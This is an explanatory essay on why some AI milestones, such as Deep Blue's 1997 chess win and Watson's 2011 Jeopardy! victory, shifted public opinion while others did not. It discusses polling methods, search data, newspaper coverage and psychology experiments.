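# Why some AI milestones shifted public opinion while others barely registered

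## What does it mean for an AI milestone to shift opinion, and how can it be measured?

An AI milestone is a publicly reported first in what an AI system can do. Five examples date from 1997 to 2022. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the most successful players in the history of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, won four out of five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest living players of the board game Go. In 2020 the San Francisco company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next), and at first let only approved applicants use it. On November 30, 2022 OpenAI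 released ChatGPT, a conversational program based on a later model of the same family, on the web for anyone to try. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are a sixth, recent example.

An AI milestone shifts public opinion if people's beliefs or feelings about AI end up different from what they would have been without it. This is hard to measure because beliefs and feelings can change in different directions, and because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, such as how people would have seen AI if Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in 1997.

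### Four things that can move separately

An AI milestone can change people's attention, their capability beliefs (what they think AI can do now or will do by some date), their attitudes (how they feel about AI) and their behavior. It can change some of these without changing the others. For example, someone could follow a chess match for a week and conclude that computers now play chess better than people but do nothing else better, without feeling or acting any differently. That person's attention changed a lot and their capability belief changed a little, but their attitude and behavior stayed the same. At the level of a country, behavior includes policy, meaning what voters demand and what governments do.

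In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) separate thinking, feeling and acting, and warn against inferring one from another. Supporting some use of AI, for instance, does not directly indicate that a person intends to use it. They also examined what pollsters ask, using AI SHARE, a database of survey questions from 2014 to 2023. In its 189 surveys of the public, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, 7% concerned behavior and 4% concerned feelings. The 88% figure is of limited use because it combines judgments of whether AI is a good thing with beliefs about what AI can do.

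Where pollsters have measured more than one of the four, the results have diverged. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for their report *Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. That is a strong belief in AI capability for two years before GPT-3, though people who have no idea may also give answers near 54%. Support for developing such machines was lukewarm, with 31% in favor and 27% opposed.

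People's views of AI's abilities can also improve over time while their views of its overall harm stay nearly the same. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than a person at driving a car fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. The share fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. Over the same period, the share who think AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%.

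Behavior and policy can also change before general attitudes do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of Americans interviewed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within sampling error.

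### Whom the pollsters reach

Surveys measure opinion directly, but their quality depends first on how pollsters find respondents. Pollsters draw a probability sample at random, now usually from a list of postal addresses, while an opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a comparison from the summer of 2021, in which researchers gave the same questionnaire to three panels of each kind, 29,937 American adults in all, and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks such as official vote counts. The opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. For adults under 30, the average misses were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

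Online opt-in polls are unreliable partly because some people click through them for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a survey that set four traps for 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network the researchers had made up. Eighteen percent fell for at least one trap. For AI, this matters most when the true figure is small. If 6% of an opt-in panel had said in autumn 2020 that they had used GPT-3, the result would have been worthless, because a product that doesn't exist can get the same share. A margin of error doesn't help either. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, which considers it misleading to report one for an opt-in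 sample.

Enns and Marshall (2026), however, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a dependable sign of an accurate survey. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts surveys of both kinds, so they have an interest in the answer. But probability panels have faults too. All three in the 2021 test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, apparently because civically engaged people are more likely to join. Such people may well follow technology news more closely than others do, in which case even good surveys overstate attention somewhat. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods work at Pew Research Center, grants in the center's *Q&A* on the state of polling that opt-in polls can match probability polls on a broad question put to all adults. But opt-in polls go wrong on young people and rare behaviors.

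That last concession matters for the older evidence on AI, most of which does not come from probability samples. Only 18% of the AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues could classify used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no adjustment. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents came from YouGov's panel, which is also opt-in, though weighted to match the population. Their headline figures come from broad questions put to all adults and probably hold up, but their finer breakdowns deserve less confidence.

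### What the pollsters ask

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) collected five recent American surveys that ask about AI in different ways, all with probability samples. He excluded opt-in polls because they can be unreliable, and cites an extreme example in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when a probability panel was asked the same question.

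Four of the five appear below. The first row comes from Pew Research Center (2026) and the last from Quinnipiac University (2026).

| Pollster | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More AI in daily life: concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | AI's harm against its good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the U.S. over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
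| Quinnipiac University | AI's harm against its good in the respondent's own life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

Every row leans negative, and Roser rightly makes that his main finding. For measuring a shift, though, the differences between the rows are the more instructive part. Quinnipiac's interviewers were at work in March 2026 and Gallup's in May. Someone who joined up the two polls would report that the share of Americans who see more good than harm in AI had collapsed from 34% to 9% in two months. Almost all of that gap must come from the questions. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and judging by these figures the mildly favorable take it more readily than the mildly unfavorable. (The comparison is not clean, since Quinnipiac's question was about the respondent's own life.)

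Forcing people to choose between two feelings also changes the results. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that the same Quinnipiac poll asked about each feeling separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those figures total 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both. When the question sets one feeling against the other, as Pew Research Center's does, the excited share falls to 9%.

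A survey can track opinion more reliably by repeating one question in the same words, and Pew's series, which began in 2021, comes close to doing so. In November 2021, Pew gave a short definition of AI and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs." From December 2022, it dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)." The answer options stayed the same, and Pew presents the results as one trend, with the old wording in a footnote. Roser also flags the change. The percentages alone don't show how the new wording affected answers. It may have had no effect. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether respondents read about "AI," "robots" or both in a statement about careful management, and found no detectable difference. But 82% of people agreed with the statement whichever term it used, so the wording had little room to matter.

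### Search data and the vanishing spike

A survey has to be running at the right time, but search records accumulate whether or not anyone planned to study them, which makes them attractive for events that pollsters missed. The usual source is Google Trends. Google says the service takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a topic by all searches from the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. Terms that few people look up appear as 0, and Google adds random noise to protect privacy. Google also cautions that Trends is not a substitute for a poll. A spike shows that many people searched for a topic, but not why they did.

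Google Trends data start in 2004, so they do not cover Deep Blue. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) note that Google changed how it collects or locates searches in 2011, 2016 and 2022, the same years as Watson, AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The 2022 change raised reported volumes, and they conclude that figures from after January of that year are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Search volumes for the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT therefore cannot be compared directly.

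The scale itself causes a bigger distortion, because 100 means the highest point in whatever comparison the user has chosen. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in their best months Watson drew 16 of every million searches, AlphaGo 40 and ChatGPT 4,000, and that in an ordinary month Watson drew 1 per million.

| Event | Invented peak, searches per million | Index at peak, charted alone | Index at peak, charted with ChatGPT |
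|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 16 | 100 | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |

On a chart of its own, search interest in Watson rises from 6 in an ordinary month to a peak of 100. On a chart with ChatGPT, the same peak is 0.4, which rounds to 0. Both charts are correct, but each is scaled to its own highest point. AlphaGo's value of 1 is only slightly more informative, since after rounding it could represent anything from 20 to 60 searches per million.

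Google Trends can round a query's search interest down to 0 when a much more popular query is on the same chart. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, requested search interest in five Bavarian towns for 2019, and Arnstorf, charted with Munich, scored 0 for the entire year. West's solution is to compare both queries with a third of intermediate popularity. Suppose, with invented figures, that this third query peaks at 400 searches per million. AlphaGo scores 10 when charted with it, and it scores 10 when charted with ChatGPT, which therefore peaks at 4,000. AlphaGo's peak is then 10 percent of 10 percent of ChatGPT's, or 40 per million, and rounding leaves a range of only about 36 to 44.

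Rescaling search data does not show why people searched. West points out that the most common searches are navigational, from people who type a site's name in order to go there. Many people presumably type "ChatGPT" to open it, so its curve mixes curiosity with use. The curves for the three machines known from matches and broadcasts reflect only curiosity; nobody in 2016, for example, typed "AlphaGo" to open it. The curve for "Watson" also includes searches for an actress or a fictional doctor, unless the researcher selects the topic instead of the search term.

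Google (2025) announced a programming interface that keeps its scale constant from one request to the next, which would remove some of this problem. Its data go back 1,800 days. In December 2026, that reaches the end of 2021, which covers ChatGPT but none of the other four milestones.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

Newspapers are the only source that covers the 1990s continuously. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz collected every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence," "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to rate each one on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. The workers also marked specific hopes, such as better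 healthcare, and fears, such as loss of control. Fast and Horvitz discarded the irrelevant paragraphs, counted the articles that remained in each year, and divided by the total number the *Times* published that year.

Coverage declined after the start of the 1987 AI winter, a slump in the field's reputation, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of the technology more than tripled compared with the 1980s.

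Fast and Horvitz counted by year, so their curve cannot show whether anything changed in the month of Deep Blue's win (May 1997), Watson's broadcast (February 2011) or AlphaGo's match (March 2016). They describe no jump in any of those three years. The recovery after 1995 is compatible with a Deep Blue effect, but also with several other explanations. The steep rise began more than a year before Watson's broadcast. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise unclear and mention two possibilities: progress in neural networks, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, on the field's long-term risks. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, which gave him an unusually good view of it and may have made him more likely to notice it. The data end two months after AlphaGo's match.

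The *Times* did cover the matches. "Chess" is among the keywords most closely tied to AI coverage in 1995–1999, and a 2013 article about machines that help doctors with diagnoses mentions Watson. But the study offers no evidence that the matches changed how much the *Times* wrote about AI from one year to the next.

Even that is tentative. The filter would have missed a report on the Kasparov match that said "computer" throughout and never mentioned AI or robots, which could easily shrink a Deep Blue bump. The workers also agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. And a count of articles measures what editors at one newspaper thought worth printing. Fast and Horvitz did check one of their findings on Reddit, where fear of losing control rose between 2010 and 2015 much as it had in the *Times*. That gives some reassurance about long trends, but little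 about single events.

### From a difference to a cause

Even when a sound survey shows that opinion has changed, it is hard to say that a milestone caused the change. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in the week of December 12–18, 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52% by the start of August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that ever since.

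ChatGPT may have raised concern by 14 points, but these polls can't establish that it did. The first two polls alone would suggest that it had no effect, and they worded the question differently. Two weeks may be too short for an effect to appear, while eight months is long enough for other events to influence opinion. In March 2023, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, and an open letter from researchers and executives called for a pause in AI development. These events could be counted as consequences of ChatGPT's success, but then the "milestone" includes most of a year of news, and it is unclear what the launch itself contributed.

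ChatGPT's effect on public opinion is hard to measure because nearly everyone heard about it, which leaves no equivalent of a drug trial's control group. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may improve people's views of it, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and one survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

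Whether opinion appears to have shifted also depends on which survey is used. From 2025 to 2026, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, while Pew's measure of concern rose from 50% to 52% over roughly the same months. Both are probability surveys, but someone looking for an event that frightened Americans that year would have had a change to explain in Gallup's data and very little in Pew's. A stable overall figure can also hide large changes that cancel out. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

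Experimenters can get better evidence by showing a demonstration to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not see it, although watching a video in a survey is a much weaker experience than living through a week when everyone is talking about the same match. Re-interviewing the same people does not explain why opinion changed, but it does rule out a different mix of respondents as the cause. The Annenberg panel kept 93% of its members between the two waves, and the rise in opposition to data centers was as large within individuals as between the two samples.

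Frequent polling also helps, because a jump in opinion from one month to the next has fewer possible explanations than a jump from one year to the next. Dreksler and colleagues found very few surveys that frequent. Their best example is the German MeMo:KI project, which surveyed about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Among other things, it asked which tasks they thought AI could do at all, so it measured beliefs about AI's capabilities before and after ChatGPT's release. No comparable data turned up for IBM's Deep Blue or Watson. The earliest questions in AI SHARE date from 2014, seventeen years after Deep Blue and three after Watson.

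## Why did Deep Blue become famous without convincing people that machines could think?

Deep Blue's fame is easy to document, partly because IBM paid people to measure it. It is much harder to determine what the public concluded about machines, since searches turned up no poll from 1996 to 1998 about the match or about whether machines can think. The claim that the win changed few minds rests on what columnists, philosophers and engineers said, and on much later experiments about how people react to news of AI advances.

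### The match and the machine

Kasparov had good reason to expect an easy win in the New York rematch. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), he had beaten an earlier version of the program in 1989 and another in Philadelphia in February 1996, where he lost the first game, worked out the program's weaknesses and won 4–2. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch.

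The match began on May 3, 1997, and Kasparov won the first game. In the second, he aimed for a closed position because computers had usually played such positions without a clear plan. In a closed position, locked pawns leave little to calculate, and long-range plans decide the game. Deep Blue slowly built up pressure until he resigned. By the next day, fans analyzing the game on the Internet had found that he could have forced a draw. The next three games were draws. On May 11, Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

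Chess programs of this kind search a branching tree of the machine's possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on for several moves. The program scores the position at the end of each line and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine, a rule called minimax. Suppose move A leads to a position worth +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0. The program plays B, because a competent opponent would answer A with the −5 reply. The program also saves time by cutting branches. Once it has calculated that B guarantees at least 0, it can drop A as soon as it finds the −5 reply, without looking at the other replies.

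Deep Blue did this at an average of 200 million positions a second, using 480 purpose-built chess chips, according to Hoekenga's 2007 MIT thesis, *Mind over Machine* (Schaeffer and Plaat count 512 chips). At three minutes a move, that makes 36 billion positions. Its play also depended on a scoring formula that considered up to 8,000 features of a position, most of which the IBM team set by hand with advice from grandmasters. For example, a rook on an open column earned extra credit, and a rook behind an enemy pawn earned less. The team also stored about 4,000 opening positions and a complete table of endings with five or fewer pieces.

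One move in the second game unsettled Kasparov more than the rest. Deep Blue passed up a tempting queen move for a quiet bishop move, and he later wrote in *Time* magazine that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger." Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the choice to a longer search. The program first preferred the queen move, but the move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would have gained good play in return for lost material. The program therefore searched for about fifteen minutes instead of the usual three, and found the bishop move. It missed the draw at the end of the game because the drawing line was slightly longer than it could search.

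### How many people noticed

IBM accredited more than 300 journalists for the 1997 match, though its press room had space for only 90. Spectators watched on screens in an auditorium with up to 500 seats, most of them priced at $25, and five of the six games sold out. *Newsweek* ran a cover story titled "The Brain's Last Stand," and newspapers across the United States put the result on their front pages. The press mostly told it as the story of one man defending humanity, which had changed by the time of AlphaGo. People also followed the moves online. Hartston (1997), in *In a Deep Blue mood*, a column for the *Independent*, recalls that IBM's site for the 1996 match drew over a million hits an hour and collapsed. He needed four days to find the current game on the 1997 site.

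IBM's own figures are much larger and deserve more suspicion. The company estimated that the match brought it $500 million of free publicity, twice what it had reported for 1996, and its publicists counted more than three billion "impressions." An impression is one person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue once, so three billion could mean 300 million people ten times each or 30 million people a hundred times each. The people counting had an interest in a high total. PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* reported that three full-time employees of TSI, the agency that promoted the match for IBM, were going through a five-inch binder of clippings days after the final game. A TSI executive told the newsletter that IBM had staged the match mainly because it expected this much interest.

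A better sign of lasting fame is the "Q Score," which the polling company Marketing Evaluations calculates for advertisers from how many people know a celebrity and how much they like them. In 2000 Deep Blue became the first computer to get one, according to an IBM press release carried by the supercomputing publication HPCwire. Three years after the match, about half of the 1,200 Americans who answered the survey by mail were familiar with the machine. Its score was 9, the same as the actress Carmen Electra's and far below Albert Einstein's 56. IBM chose to publish these results, and people can claim to know things they have never heard of. But among Internet users in the survey, 45% had heard of Deep Blue and only 14% had heard of Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the software company Oracle, so respondents were not simply saying yes to everything. The score measures recognition and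 liking, and respondents were not asked what they thought Deep Blue could do.

Deep Blue also became famous in a year when Americans paid unusually little attention to the news. Pew Research Center's *High Personal Contentment, Low News Interest* (1997) reports that an average of 19% of the public followed the major stories "very closely" that year, down from 25% over 1986–1996. The death of Princess Diana drew 54%, and the tenth most followed story, the birth of septuplets in Iowa, drew 29%. The chess match is not in the top ten, so either Pew never asked about it or no more than about 29% of Americans followed it very closely. A figure that low would be unsurprising. Parker and Deane (1997), in *Ten Years of the Pew News Interest Index*, averaged a decade of such questions and found that 25% of people had followed the typical science story very closely, and 24% the typical sports story.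 They also found that how closely people said they followed a subject often didn't match how much they knew about it. People said they ignored celebrity scandals but answered questions about them better than questions on almost anything else.

The match was probably widely known but not very closely followed. Half the country could recognize Deep Blue's name in 2000, but probably far fewer people could have said how the machine worked.

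### What people made of the win

The nearest thing to a poll on the subject is a question that GovAI's *Trend across time* traces through eight U.S. National Science Foundation surveys between 1983 and 2003. The surveys asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. People's opinions on that could change independently of their opinions on whether a chess machine thinks.

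Two observers described the public reaction differently. According to MIT News' *Here & There*, Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, told a newspaper two days after the match that more of the public now recognized that the computer had played like a person. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told Hoekenga ten years later that "everybody rushed to reassuring pieces" about how computers could not think. These were impressions, and both may be right, because people can accept that a computer played like a person without believing that it thinks like one.

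The columnist Charles Krauthammer responded with alarm in *Be Afraid* (*Weekly Standard*, 1997). The essay focused on the second game rather than the final result, which a slip in the opening had decided. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Grandmasters said that if they had not known who was playing, they would have taken Deep Blue's second game for the work of a great human player. Krauthammer concluded that the machine had passed Turing's test, though only for chess, and that its builders had not been trying to pass it. He argued that if enough calculation could accidentally produce something like intuition in chess, it might do the same elsewhere, just as evolution had produced minds by adding neurons. He thought a more general machine intelligence might take decades.

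Kasparov's reaction was less consistent. In 1989 he had said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. He was confident going into the 1997 match. In a documentary quoted by CBS News' *Almanac* (2015), he said of that stage, "Machines are stupid." After Deep Blue won the second game, he hinted that a person had intervened, likening one of its moves to the footballer Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal. After the fifth game he said that he was afraid, and at the closing press conference he said that Deep Blue "hasn't proven anything." Yet *Brave New Chess World*, an article published that month by Chabris, the editor of the *American Chess Journal*, reports that Kasparov credited the machine with a new kind of intelligence.

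It is striking that the person who revised his view most visibly was the only one who had sat across from the machine for six games and probed it with positions of his own choosing. (He also had a defeat to explain, and a mysterious opponent makes a better excuse than a memory lapse. Accusing IBM of cheating was, as Schaeffer and Plaat remark, perhaps the biggest compliment he could have paid the program.)

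Most specialists were unmoved because they had watched chess programs improve for decades and expected a win sooner or later. Schaeffer and Plaat say, however, that most of the computer-chess community did not expect it yet. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, said that nobody knew how to get a machine to understand a simple children's story. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Hoekenga that calling Deep Blue a step toward human intelligence was like calling an ape's climb up a tree a step toward flying to the moon. Another philosopher, John Searle, denied that the machine had even played chess, because it did not know what a knight was. He also did not see why reporters asked him about a blow to human dignity, since his car had long been faster than any runner.

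Some newspaper columnists made the same argument more bluntly. In *Man vs. Machine*, a column in a Japanese weekly for learners of English, Hards called Deep Blue stupid and said the match proved only that chess is a giant math problem. His reasons were partly wrong. He wrote that the machine examined every possible move and would always make the same one in the same position. But chess programs skip most unpromising lines, and Deep Blue did not always choose the same move, because its processors could exchange results in a different order each time.

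IBM's own engineers said that Deep Blue was not intelligent. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said that it was not an artificial intelligence project in any way. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's chips, insisted that the only intelligence at the board was Kasparov's, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. These statements seem an underrated reason why Deep Blue's fame did not change beliefs about machines. IBM had spent heavily to present the match as a contest between man and machine, but its engineers gave everyone who asked a simple and accurate explanation of why the winner was not thinking. People who heard both could be thrilled by the match without concluding that machines could think.

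Two arguments reassured people that Deep Blue was not thinking, and the second is stronger. The first was that it won by brute-force calculation, not judgment. Chabris thought this irrelevant. He believed that chess masters who saw the second and sixth games without the players' names would guess that Deep Blue was the grandmaster, and that if the moves are that good, it hardly matters where they came from. Whether he is right depends on whether "thinking" describes what a system achieves or how it achieves it, which no chess match could settle. The second argument was that Deep Blue could do only one thing. This holds under either meaning of "thinking", because the questioner in Turing's test may ask about anything, and a machine that can answer only with chess moves could not answer a question about the weather.

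### When a solved problem stops counting

AI researchers had seen this reaction before. People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. This is now usually called the AI effect, and Hoekenga found researchers calling it "disappearing AI." Henry Lieberman of the MIT Media Lab gave the example of software that turns scanned pages into editable text. This was a hard AI problem, but once the software worked and came free with every scanner, people no longer thought of it as AI. He compared it to a magic trick, which stops being magic when you see how it is done.

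Just before the match that Deep Blue won, Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a conference paper objecting to IBM's statements that the machine did not use AI. He worried that if every success moved out of the field, AI would be left with only the failures. By 2007 this bothered him less, and he compared it to physics and biology splitting off from natural philosophy.

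Chess is an especially clear case because researchers once expected so much of it. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped a chess program would help solve more important problems. Many early researchers thought pure intelligence had an essence and that chess was a good place to look for it.

Dropping chess from the list of signs of intelligence can be sound reasoning. Until the 1990s, everyone who played chess at championship level was a human with many other abilities, so it was natural to infer those abilities from the chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 1% chance that IBM had built a broadly intelligent machine, and that such a machine would have a 50% chance of beating Kasparov while a narrow one would have a 1% chance. After the win, they should raise their estimate that the machine was broadly intelligent to about 34%. Then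 they learn that a narrow machine can play at that level by searching 200 million positions a second, and they raise its chance of winning to 50%. Both kinds of machine are now equally likely to win, so the win is no longer evidence of broad intelligence and their estimate returns to 1%.

Some specialists were already making this argument before the match. Shortly before it, David Stork, who worked on pattern recognition, wrote an essay for IBM's website calling chess the last high-profile AI problem that fast hardware could solve. He argued that the field would then have to turn to problems that need pattern recognition and strategy. Dreyfus and Searle had been making their objections for far longer.

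The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger against people who stopped counting chess as something that requires thinking but stayed just as confident about everything else on their list. If chess had seemed to need intuition and turned out not to, the same could be true of other tasks that seem to need it, and a careful person would have become less confident that computers could never write or translate. In 2007, when the museum curator Chris Garcia suggested that the next comparable shock might be a computer that makes a decent film, Hoekenga found the idea ridiculous, then realized a few seconds later that many people had once felt that way about chess.

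One way to tell the two apart is to see whether people name the next test in advance and stand by it. Kasparov named one in 1989, but when Deep Blue beat him, he did not conclude that it could write plays, as his test implied. His test was a poor one, so abandoning it was reasonable. Hards said he would start to worry when programs wrote more interesting novels than people do. Minsky's test was whether a machine could answer questions about a children's story. ChatGPT could do this in 2022, so Minsky's test, at least, was a real one that machines later passed.

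McDermott's position between the two sides seems the most defensible. He called Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent" and saw brute force as one more tool for building machines with broader abilities. Someone who took that view in 1997 would have changed their mind a great deal about chess but only a little about computers in general.

### What people do when they read that AI is advancing

The AI effect is usually a claim that researchers make about other people, but psychologists have tested something close to it. Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants. News of AlphaGo prompted the work, because they noticed that people discussing its wins tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do.

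*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), an article for Stanford's business school, describes the study's design. The researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

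In the main experiment, the researchers assigned about 800 people to read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Further studies tested whether any humanlike thing would have the same effect and whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

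The researchers had also expected people to move the goalposts by treating shared attributes such as logic as less important once machines had them. Instead, people rated logic and language as no less essential to being human than before, and only raised the importance of attributes such as love and humor. If people in 1997 reacted the same way, they could go on admiring chess as a human achievement, rather than dismissing it as trivial, and care more about what the machine lacked. The late-night hosts David Letterman and Jay Leno joked about such shortcomings, saying that Deep Blue couldn't jump over a fence or go on a date.

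However, these experiments measured what participants thought makes people human, not their beliefs about AI. A person can decide that love matters more to being human while also deciding that computers are far more capable than they had thought. Participants answered right after reading, so the studies don't show whether the change lasts. Santoro and Monin also point out that they collected their data before ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience.

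Later work suggests that direct exposure may have a different effect. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that after exposure to such models, people saw the attributes of a mind as less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. The two results don't strictly conflict, since an attribute can become both less unique and more essential. But people who come to see a mind as less unique to humans have moved toward the conclusion that most commentators resisted in 1997, when nobody outside IBM's circle could try Deep Blue for themselves.

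## Why did Watson's win on Jeopardy! leave so little trace?

Pew Research Center asked Americans about Watson the day after its last broadcast, something no pollster is known to have done for Deep Blue, but it asked only how much they had heard. No poll turned up on whether the win changed people's beliefs about computers, so the view that Watson left little trace rests mostly on impressions. That view is more convincing about beliefs than about fame, because many people still remember Watson's name.

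### A quiz show with a computer in it

IBM chose *Jeopardy!* because it wanted a research challenge that would rival popular interest in Deep Blue and also bear on its business, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) write in *Building Watson*. In the quiz, a host reads a clue, the first of three contestants to buzz in may respond, and a wrong response costs money. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. They played in January 2011 at an IBM laboratory, before an audience of company executives and clients, and the show aired the contest on February 14–16. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reported final scores of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

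Watson received each clue as text and had no Internet connection. It first worked out what kind of thing the clue asked for. For a clue about the Semitic language from which Maltese developed, for example, Watson would look for a language and not just for pages about Maltese (Keany, 2011, *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy!*). It then searched the equivalent of 68 million pages of stored text for candidate answers. Many algorithms scored each candidate, but none was reliable alone, so a machine-learning method combined their scores into a single confidence figure. If the best candidate's figure was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer. The whole process took about three seconds.

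Deciding when to stay silent mattered as much as finding answers. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with a system that would get 40 of every 100 clues right if it answered them all. Suppose it answered only the 50 clues it was surest of. With perfect confidence figures, those 50 would include all 40 it could get right, so 80% of its answers would be correct. With meaningless figures, only 40% would be. Past champions had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and gotten 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings had answered 62% on average and gotten 92% of those right.

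Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the second broadcast, in a round where every contestant must respond. The category was "U.S. Cities," and the clue described a city with one airport named for a World War II hero and another named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks to signal low confidence. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2015), its confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On a regular clue it would almost certainly have stayed silent, as it did on one about Harry Potter's enemy Voldemort, when its top answer had 37% confidence. The mistake cost Watson only the $947 it had bet.

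### What Pew asked

Pew's interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,001 adults between February 17 and 20, 2011. They read out six recent news stories and asked whether people had heard a lot, a little or nothing at all about each one. Pew Research Center's *Many Keep Watch on State, Federal Budget Debates* (2011) gives these results:

| Story | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
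| Attack on CBS reporter Lara Logan in Egypt | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Protests in Wisconsin over union bargaining rights | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Watson winning *Jeopardy!* | 22% | 35% | 42% |
| Possible shutdown of the federal government | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Bankruptcy of the bookstore chain Borders | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Donald Trump hinting at a run for president | 9% | 44% | 47% |

The margin of sampling error was four points, so Watson's 22% is indistinguishable from the figures for the shutdown and for Borders. The gaps between Watson and the two stories above it are also too small to rely on, and only Trump's hints clearly trailed Watson. The quiz result therefore did respectably, reaching about as many people as the prospect of a government shutdown in a week when unrest in the Middle East and budget fights filled the news.

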